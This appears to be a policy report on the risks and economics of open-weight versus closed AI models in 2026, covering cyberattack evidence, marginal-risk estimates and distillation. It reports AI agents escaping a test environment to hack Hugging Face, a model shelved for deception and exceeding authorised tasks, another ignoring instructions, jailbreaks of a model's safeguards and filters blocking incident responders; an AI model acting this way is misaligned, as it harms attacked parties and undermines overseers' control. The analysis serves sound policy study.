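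On 13 June Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. It published the weights on 16 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Customers began to regain access to Fable on 1 July.

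The episode proves that a government can have a closed model switched off worldwide in an evening. Nobody could have done that to GLM-5.2 from 16 June onward. The episode also supports a point that Anthropic made about its own model in June and defenders of open weights made in July: if other models have the same ability, restricting one mostly hurts the people who obey the restriction.

It doesn't prove that the order backfired by creating an open rival. Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 overnight, although it may have timed the launch. It is also unclear whether many of Fable's customers switched. GLM-5.2's traffic on Vercel's gateway rose steeply while Fable was unavailable, but cheap new models often grow quickly from a small base. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and its customers could go back to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which stayed online.

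GLM-5.2 wasn't a full replacement either, because it was clearly weaker than Fable on general benchmarks and some months behind the best closed models at hacking. The order removed any ability unique to Fable from the market for 19 days. Controlling a single model can work while that model is ahead of all the others, and the capability lag suggests that such a lead lasts months. In June the government apparently used this method against an ability that several models already had.

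### Differences between developers

Some of the risk from open-weight models comes from their developers' safety practices rather than openness itself. SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and potentially harmful biology tasks. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had published no safety framework for it.

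Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more. Some users would have removed the refusals, but many people never modify a model, and refusals would have stopped those who lacked the skill or patience to remove them. But Claude's score isn't a good target, because a model that refuses every request about hacking is also useless to defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 that summer because American models would not examine malicious code.

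Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. It withheld the weights at launch on 14 August because the model had become better at hacking than expected. It then evaluated the model with vetted security partners and published the weights on 28 August, later than it had announced. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

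The delay is good evidence that open-weight developers, including Chinese ones, will sometimes wait. It is weaker evidence that the released model was safer. Z.ai told reporters it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is necessarily included when someone downloads the weights. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but outsiders can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3.

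Z.ai also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while it was still holding back the main model. The more of the larger model's hacking skill Flash has, the less useful the delay was.

### Whether only open models run ahead

Closed models can also get ahead of governance, and Claim A would be misleading if it implied otherwise. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym when agents running on two of its most advanced models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own analysis, which Mitchell cites, counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about one every 25 seconds.

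According to Soares, nobody had previously reported an AI agent mounting an unplanned cyberattack on its own. At the time, the US framework did not exist, and the European Commission could not fine anyone for another three weeks. A review before release would have come too late anyway, because the agents got out during testing. The EU's duties start earlier, since a developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold.

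The failure had more to do with the systems around the models than with who could download them. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, argues in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the isolated environment it runs in. The developer of a closed model can set some of these limits for everyone, but each person who runs an open model sets their own, and criminals will not set any.

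Closed models can therefore get ahead of the rules too, but their developers can usually act afterwards. OpenAI alone held the models that attacked Hugging Face, so it could stop using them or repair the test environment without tracing copies. It could also decide never to sell a model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety lead, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

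No law forced OpenAI to do this, and a developer in more of a hurry might have gone ahead. Open-weight developers can also hold a model back. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights 14 days after launching the model, and could have waited longer. But once the weights are uploaded, an open-weight developer can't reverse its decision the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so any research that might change its mind has to be done before then. Z.ai's 14 days were less than Solaiman allowed for a substantial study of social effects.

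## Attacks and defence with open models: the evidence so far

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do little about misuse. How much harm follows depends on what attackers could already do without those weights, which is the subject of Claim A's third step. Nearly all the evidence from real attacks concerns hacking, and most of it dates from the past 15 months.

### How to estimate marginal risk

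The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two futures:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

An estimate of the harm a new open-weight model adds has to start with a specific threat, such as a gang that breaks into hospital networks and demands a ransom. The next step is to find out what the gang can already do with ordinary hacking software, older open-weight models, and closed models reached through stolen accounts. Existing defences matter too, since hospitals already stop many attacks and might stop the new ones. Only damage that would not have happened without the new model counts as added harm.

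Suppose the gang makes 100 attempts a year and 5% succeed, so it breaks into five hospitals. A new open-weight model makes attempts cheaper, and the gang now makes 300. At the same success rate it breaks into 15 hospitals, and the release has added ten break-ins. But hospitals can use the model too. If they fix enough weaknesses to cut the success rate to 3%, the release has added only four break-ins. If they cut it to 1%, the gang breaks into three hospitals, and the release has prevented two break-ins.

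The gang used no new techniques in any of these cases, but the marginal risk isn't necessarily zero, because a model can add harm just by making familiar attacks cheaper.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Researchers rarely have numbers like these, so they usually measure what a model can do and compare it with what is already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They call this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

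The modified gpt-oss was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High" capability in its safety framework. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near its level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

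The study's main strength is that it tested what an attacker could turn the model into, using training methods better than most attackers have. Its weaknesses are that OpenAI was judging its own product and that attackers can keep improving their methods for as long as copies of the model exist. It also compared only abilities, and did not estimate how well existing defences would hold or how many people an attack would hurt.

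### The moving baseline

Comparing a model with others already available can hide a large increase in risk. If every new open-weight model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, then after 15 releases the best model is about twice as capable as at the start (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Yet every developer could truthfully say that its own release was marginal. The gpt-oss release looked marginal in biology partly because someone else had already published a model about as good.

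The usual reply is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if an equally capable one is already public. That is a good answer for a developer, which controls only its own releases, but not for a government, whose rule would apply to every developer. A government should compare what would happen if all developers published with what would happen if none did.

OpenAI's study partly avoided the problem because it also used a fixed baseline, the "High" threshold, which does not change when a competitor publishes a model. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss stayed below it. But fixed thresholds also need revising, because an ability that was dangerous in 2025 may do less damage after defenders have fixed the flaws it would have exploited.

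### What GLM-5.3 can do in tests

GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than earlier open-weight models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the figures from Anthropic's September report. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks drawn from other open-source projects, GLM-5.3 gained full control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, and it produced a working attack from previously unknown flaws with less than an hour of supervision. Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200.

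Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but that it can also help defenders. Other groups have confirmed much of what they say about the model's ability. The American and Japanese institutes got similar results on ExploitBench, and Epoch used GLM-5.3 to build its own working attack on Firefox. But all of this evidence comes from laboratories. Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments, and a real attacker still has to reach victims, avoid detection and make use of the access.

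In early October, Lambert argued that the real world had hardly changed in the month since Z.ai published the weights. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals "would be an actual disaster". Lambert replied that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, causing more incidents but no step change in risk. A run of critical flaws in PHP, GitLab and other widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for a costly change in how the industry works with software.

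Lambert is right that the worst predictions have not come true so far, but that doesn't show that publishing Mythos in April would have been safe. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for months. Attackers with Mythos in April would have found far fewer of those flaws fixed. A quiet September may be evidence that the delay worked. September was also a short test, since victims of espionage often don't notice a break-in for months.

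### Attacks on real targets

The best-documented attack linked to open models hit Taiwan's government in early July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security company, found the attackers' working files and reported that a group of AI agents ran 12 waves of attacks over about four days. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the agents got into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack and said it came from overseas and combined conventional hacking with AI agents, but did not blame a particular country.

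News reports said that the attackers used open-source AI. Hermes and OpenClaw, the two programs that organised the agents' work, are certainly open-source, but such programs can usually run on either closed or open-weight models, and it is less clear which models the attackers used. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the models as open-source, while the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, lists only "large language models". The models at first refused to carry out parts of the attack, and the operators had to persuade them. If the models were open-weight, the operators had apparently not removed the refusals, although being able to do so is the main advantage that open weights would have given them. The attack took place before Moonshot published K3's weights and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's, so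 it can't be evidence about either model.

The agents did not replace skilled people entirely. Dream found that the system needed careful adjustment to the task, and a security executive quoted by SecureWorld pointed out that the agents relied on known kinds of weakness, not novel exploits. The attack's speed and low cost were more unusual than its methods.

A second case from that month depended more clearly on an open-weight developer's model. A Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek to attack computer systems after Western AI services refused to help, according to the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, so it deserves less weight than Taiwan's official confirmation. If the hacker used DeepSeek's own service, publishing the weights made no difference, and the problem would be the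 company's refusal policy.

The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that hackers more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek. They also used Claude Code and ChatGPT, so the increase can't all be due to DeepSeek.

The broadest evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which hears about attacks on organisations in many sectors. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed this largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to AI services. Attackers reportedly used one of the hacking programs to break into the European Commission in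 October.

The NCSC's finding is good evidence that AI is making attacks cheaper and more frequent, and the agency doesn't sell AI models or compete with anyone who does. The finding is weaker evidence about open weights, because it doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access. The rise in attacks began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the hacking software was spreading at the same time.

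The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But the attacks were faster, more thorough and cheaper. A gang that can make 300 attempts instead of 100 can do real harm. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the activity is noisy enough to be easy to detect for now.

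Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, because AI can assist a growing number of attacks while most of the new flaws go unused.

### Attacks with closed models

Hackers used a closed model to run a largely automated espionage campaign ten months before the attack on Taiwan. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers,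 and got into a small number of them. Researchers noted that this campaign also needed a lot of human work.

There were other cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Determined attackers can evidently make some progress with a closed model, and those who lose their accounts may be able to buy access from resellers.

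Anthropic cut off the espionage group and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards and warn others. The cases therefore show that keeping a model closed limits misuse but does not prevent it. The size of this effect is hard to judge because Anthropic can report only the operations it catches.

For the same reason, a count of known incidents can't show which kind of model attackers prefer. Closed developers search their own records for misuse and publish what they find. Researchers learned how the attack on Taiwan worked because they came across 160 megabytes of the attackers' files online. A more careful group with a private model might leave no sign that it had used AI, so public records probably understate the use of open-weight models.

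### How Hugging Face used an open model

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company's own AI monitoring detected the intrusion. To work out what the agents had done, its security team first sent the logs to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safety filters blocked the requests. In a statement quoted by Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2*, Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

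The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company. SC Media reports that Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it stands to gain from this advice, but its account of the blocked requests is specific and believable.

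*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a newsletter column, presents the episode as the reverse of what closed labs had predicted, because closed models caused the attack and then failed to help with the defence. The failure to help is the stronger argument for open weights. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's refused to help, but in both cases the trouble came from the developer's choices, which a closed developer can change. OpenAI and Anthropic already let registered organisations use their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registering before an attack would solve much of the problem Hugging Face had, but it would not help a company that the developer turns down or one that can't send its logs outside the company.

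### Whether AI helps software's defenders more

The case for giving everyone a strong hacking model is that a flaw needs to be found only once. After the software's maker fixes it, everyone who installs the fix is protected from attacks that use that flaw. Makers can also run the model on new code and fix some flaws before releasing it. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October.

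Z.ai had already found the software flaws when it announced the model, two weeks before it published the weights. Anthropic's selected partners found other flaws with a model that was never public. Large searches of important software therefore don't require open weights. Open weights help most with software that no selected partner checks, such as a small company's own website or a hospital's custom database.

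Attackers have the advantage that finding a flaw helps them immediately, while a fix helps only after people install it. The number of flaws an attacker can use against a given target is roughly

usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of them the target has not fixed

Suppose attackers find 5 of the 100 flaws in a product, and a hospital using it has fixed 10% of those 5, leaving 4.5 unfixed on average. If a new model lets attackers find 50, the hospital must have fixed 91% of them to be no worse off. A cloud service that updates itself every day could plausibly manage that, but a hospital with old equipment is very unlikely to. Defenders can do better if they run the same model first, because they will probably find many of the same flaws.

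David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders also need a model they can trust. In some of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Such behaviour may matter less to an attacker than to a hospital that gives an agent access to its network.

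Simple defences still work against AI agents. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own targets after a single instruction from a person. Ordinary good configuration, which defenders can do without any AI model, stopped the agent.

The balance may change as models improve. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find a real weakness. The most capable models in AISI's tests have always been closed. If these two are also closed, and open models still lag by 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could match them by the middle of 2027. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours and to connect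 fewer systems to the internet.

### Why biology is different

Defences against a new disease can't be sent out like a software update. A vaccine takes months or years to develop, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. A model that helped someone make a dangerous virus would also help vaccine developers, but their work would take much longer to have an effect. Fairly few laboratories do this defensive work, so developers of closed models could also give them special access without giving it to everyone.

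However, a would-be biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a downloaded model doesn't provide. Governments can control some of the materials and equipment whether or not the weights are released. A model adds much less risk if the attacker's main difficulty is laboratory work than if it is knowing what to do. Developers can also leave dangerous biology out of the training data, but this approach works much less well for hacking.

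There is much less evidence on biology than on hacking. OpenAI's study found that gpt-oss added little, but that model is 16 months old, and the best open-weight models are now far more capable. The British and American government assessments of K3, and the American assessment of GLM-5.3, covered hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, which is a reason to worry about Z.ai's safeguards but doesn't show that its answers would bring anyone closer to a weapon. Anthropic's September report includes attempts to misuse Claude for biological research, though Claude is a closed model.

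Lambert's April essay in Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, called the older fears about biology "more hypothetical" and the hacking risk more concrete. That describes the evidence fairly but is a poor guide to the size of the risk, because the two kinds of harm would show up differently. Hackers make huge numbers of attempts, so a model that helps them should soon affect the statistics. A biological attack would be rare, so several years without one would be weak evidence about whether the chance had doubled.

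The forum essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Amodei has proposed against dangerous uses of AI assume that bad actors don't have the weights. If they do, defenders can still fix the flaws in software, but in biology they would have to rely on controls over materials and on public health, which take much longer to improve.

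### Which incidents needed open weights

| Event | Models used | Did it need open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models | No |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Not clearly identified | Probably not |
| Hacker whom Western services refused, July 2026 | DeepSeek | Possibly |
| Rise in attacks seen by the NCSC, since September 2026 | Open models and resold access | Some of the attacks, probably |
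| Hugging Face's investigation, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes, without prior arrangements |

The attackers in Taiwan could probably have done much the same with a closed model, since the earlier espionage group had used Claude for similar work. But the developer of a closed model might have noticed and cut them off. It would have had about four days to do so before the attack ended.

Open weights probably contributed to the rise that the NCSC reported mainly by making attacks cheaper. In AISI's simulated attacks, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost a small fraction of what Claude Opus did, though some of that saving comes from DeepSeek's own low prices rather than from open weights. If open models disappeared, some attackers would buy resold access to closed ones, while others would make fewer attempts or give up. Nobody has measured how many would do each.

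In a clear case of harm from open weights, an attacker would have run a private copy, removed its refusals, and done something they could not have done with older tools or a closed service. None of the attacks in the table clearly fits this description. GLM-5.3 is the first open-weight model that makes such a case likely, and its weights have been public for only about three months.

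## What being first is worth, and how open models reduce it

Claim B is that the leading labs resist open weights because open models cost them money. This requires that a lab earns more by being ahead than it would as one of several equals, and that open models reduce those extra earnings. Closed labs earn far more than open ones, but it is harder to work out how much of the difference comes from being first and how much open models have reduced it so far.

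### Where a first mover's advantage comes from

The standard account is *First-Mover Advantages*, a 1988 article by the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery. They argued that a pioneer can gain a technical lead through experience, research or patents. It can also buy up scarce inputs before competitors arrive, and its customers may find it costly to switch. Reputation has a similar effect, because buyers who can't easily judge quality tend to stay with the first brand that served them well.

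AI labs' technical leads are short. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months. A lead could last longer if a lab's best model speeds up research on the next one, and Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public relies heavily on this idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that using AI to improve AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. Open weights would weaken this research advantage too, because labs that are behind can use a strong open model for their own research a few months later.

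Computing power is scarce, and early revenue helps a lab reserve chips that a follower then can't get. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, puts the company's commitments to buy or lease computing power and make other purchases at about $895 billion. Moonshot, by contrast, ran short of computing power within days of launching Kimi K3. But Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of its commitments within a year, even if its customers have moved to something cheaper.

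The difficulty of switching products seems to last longer than a technical lead. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released competing products in April and May. More than a year later, by PitchBook's figures, Claude Code still had 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies. PitchBook says this is because these companies have built it into the systems that test and release their software, so replacing it takes much more than choosing another model. Some of that share must also come from Claude being good at programming, which is an advantage of quality rather than of being first.

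Other customers can leave easily, especially if they use gateways such as Vercel's. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better. The legal-software company Spellbook moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

Reputation probably helps American closed labs most with cautious buyers, such as banks, that worry about sending data to a Chinese company. Open weights can ease that worry by letting an American company host the model. Fireworks, for example, sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data, so a buyer has to trust Fireworks with its records rather than Moonshot.

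### When it is better to be second

Lieberman and Montgomery gave nearly as much attention to the disadvantages of being first. Followers can wait to see what customers want, adopt a newer technology while the pioneer is still committed to the old one, and copy the pioneer's work for less than it cost. In a 1981 study of 48 products, the economist Edwin Mansfield and colleagues found that imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation.

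Early studies found that pioneers, the first companies to enter a market, kept large market shares, but those studies mostly surveyed companies that were still in business. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records from 50 product categories to include pioneers that had disappeared. They found that almost half of all pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was about 10%. The companies that led these markets in their early growth had entered, on average, 13 years after the pioneer.

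Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that a lasting advantage is least likely where the technology and the market are both changing quickly, as they are in AI. An AI lab has to win its lead again every few months, so the length of each lead matters more to it than to a company that won its customers once and kept them.

The Google researcher whose memo leaked in 2023 had applied this thinking to language models, warning that while Google and OpenAI competed with each other, open models had been "quietly eating our lunch". The memo implied that anyone could soon copy what the leading models did, so companies would have to make their money elsewhere, for instance from applications. The researcher was right that open developers would catch up quickly, but badly underestimated how much people would pay for closed models in the meantime. Sacra estimates that Anthropic was earning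 at a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October 2026.

### What customers paid for closed models in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured how much more customers paid for closed models than for open ones. They collected daily token counts and prices for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them with scores on several benchmarks. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's brought in $76,000, the most of any open developer's.

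Those two shares are enough to work out how much more a closed-model token cost:

price ratio = (closed revenue share ÷ closed token share) ÷ (open revenue share ÷ open token share)

= (96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6

Nagle and Yue also report that closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens that summer, about eight times the $0.23 average for open models. These averages use only the price of the text a model reads, while the revenue figures also include the text it writes, which probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of figures.

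The gap in ability was much smaller. Weighted by use, open models' scores were 89.6% of closed models' scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. On the other three benchmarks, the figure ranged from 83% for programming to 97% for a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer.

Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices mainly to competition between hosts. Customers could buy DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts, but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Adding sellers of a closed model doesn't lower prices in the same way. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

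OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got far more use than Alibaba's Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on GPQA (75% against 67%) and a programming test (52% against 46%) and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. Among models with similar prices and scores, open ones were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. Nagle and Yue caution that this is a correlation, since it doesn't account for things like brand and reliability.

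To put a value on the puzzle, they looked for closed models that had an open alternative with a higher score and a lower price in the same week. They then calculated what customers would have saved by switching. Total spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on which alternative customers chose, with a median of 70.6%. Applied to an estimate of the whole market in 2025, that gives

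$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion

OpenRouter handled just under 1% of that market, so the total depends heavily on whether its customers were typical. Nagle and Yue expect the rest of the market to have used open models even less, because people come to OpenRouter to try different models. The market estimate is also uncertain, because it takes half a year of data from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies and extends it to the full year by assuming exponential growth. Two other methods put the market at $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion.

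The calculation also assumes that prices would have stayed the same if everyone had switched. Hosts would have needed many more chips, and closed labs would presumably have cut their prices to keep customers. Customers could often have made some of the saving by moving to a cheaper closed model instead. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, so he has some professional interest in the result, but the method is clear enough for others to repeat.

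For the closed labs, the $24.8 billion is revenue they kept because customers did not act on price and benchmark scores alone. Nagle and Yue also estimated that people who already used open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion for equally good closed ones. Open models in 2025 had therefore taken little revenue from the closed labs compared with what they might take later, though the second estimate leaves out any price cuts that open models had already forced on closed ones.

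### Why customers paid, and what changed in 2026

Nagle thinks some of the customers' reasons were good and others mistaken. In an interview with Eastwood for *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, he acknowledges that companies build a great deal around a closed model, so moving would be expensive, and that security and regulatory worries can be easier to settle with a closed developer. The $24.8 billion figure doesn't include those costs. But some companies wrongly believe that using an open model makes their private data public.

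There is another good reason to pay more, which benchmark scores hide. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers care about the cost of a finished task:

cost per finished task = cost of the tokens in one attempt × expected number of attempts

Suppose a closed model costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so it needs 1.25 attempts on average for each success. An open model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, so it needs two. The open model's tokens are cheaper, at $2 per success against $7.50. But if an engineer spends $10 worth of time on each failed attempt, the total is $10 for the closed model and $12 for the open one. A customer who pays six times as much per attempt may therefore be choosing sensibly, particularly for work where mistakes are expensive to find.

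By the summer of 2026 many heavy users had switched anyway, and open-weight models had passed half of all tokens, first on OpenRouter and then on Vercel's gateway. The price ratio was still between six and eight (7.8 on Vercel's gateway in August), so users probably switched mainly because open models had become good enough for more of their work. Customers kept closed models for the tasks they would pay most for.

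The rise from 2025 may be smaller than it looks. Demirer and colleagues put open models at 45% of OpenRouter's tokens in August 2025, while Nagle and Yue found no more than about 30% in any week of that summer.

### The income from a lead

A simple formula shows why a lab would care about the lag:

income from a lead = price premium × volume × months of lead

The premium is what a lab can charge above the price of the best open model. If a lab's new model earns a premium of $5 per million tokens and customers use 100 trillion tokens a month, the lead is worth $500 million a month. The lab would earn $4 billion from the premium if open developers took eight months to match the model, but $2.5 billion if they took five.

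Suppose the research behind the lead cost $3 billion. The lab makes $1 billion on it with an eight-month lead but loses $500 million with a five-month lead, so shortening the lead by less than half is enough to turn a profit into a loss.

The real effect could be larger or smaller, depending on what else changes:

| Situation | Income from the lead |
|---|---|
| Eight months at a $5 premium | $4 billion |
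| Five months at a $5 premium | $2.5 billion |
| Five months at a $4 premium, because weaker open models already compete | $2 billion |
| Five months at a $5 premium, then half the customers stay for three more | $3.25 billion |

In the last row, switching costs let the lab recover half of what it lost from the shorter lead. A tool that companies have built into their own systems may therefore be worth more to a lab than a few extra points on a benchmark.

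A shorter lead removes a larger share of the lab's revenue if volume is growing. If volume rises by 10% a month from the same starting point, the eight-month lead is worth about $5.7 billion and the five-month lead about $3.1 billion. The loss is then 47% instead of 38%, because the lab loses the last months, when the model has the most users.

An open model can reduce the premium even if hardly anyone uses it. The most a closed lab can charge a customer is roughly the price of the open model, plus what the better quality is worth to that customer, plus the cost of switching. Patience (2026), a technology analyst, argues on similar grounds in the newsletter *Edition 15* that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. Token shares don't measure this part of their effect.

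Closed labs mostly held the launch prices of their models steady in 2025, but Anthropic has since cut prices. It estimates that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or around 3% of what it would otherwise have earned, according to Sacra. Open models are an obvious possible cause, but Sacra also describes aggressive price cuts by OpenAI, and the figure doesn't separate the two effects. Competition between closed labs would push prices down even if nobody published weights.

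### How distillation saves a follower money

A leading lab spends heavily to find out what works. It tries training methods that fail, pays experts to write examples, and builds tasks for models to practise on. A follower that trains on the answers of the leader's model gets much of the benefit of this work without repeating it. The follower's model learns from those answers how to plan a long programming job, for instance, or when to check its work.

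The answers themselves are cheap. A million of them, at 10,000 tokens each, come to 10 billion tokens. At $50 per million, which Sacra gives as the price of text written by Anthropic's Fable 5.1, they would cost

10,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $500,000

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Much of that went on serving customers, and a follower must still train a large model of its own before another model's answers are useful to it, so it can't simply spend the smaller sum instead of the larger one. Still, the two sums suggest that distillation can bring the cost of copying a particular skill far below the 65% that Mansfield found for ordinary products. In his July statement, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, Amodei also argues that distillation on an industrial scale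 lets competitors close the gap with much less computing power.

If the follower then publishes its weights, other developers can build on them without ever querying the leading lab's model. The leader therefore loses more when distillation from its closed model is followed by an open release than from distillation alone, since any host can then sell a model that contains some of the leader's research.

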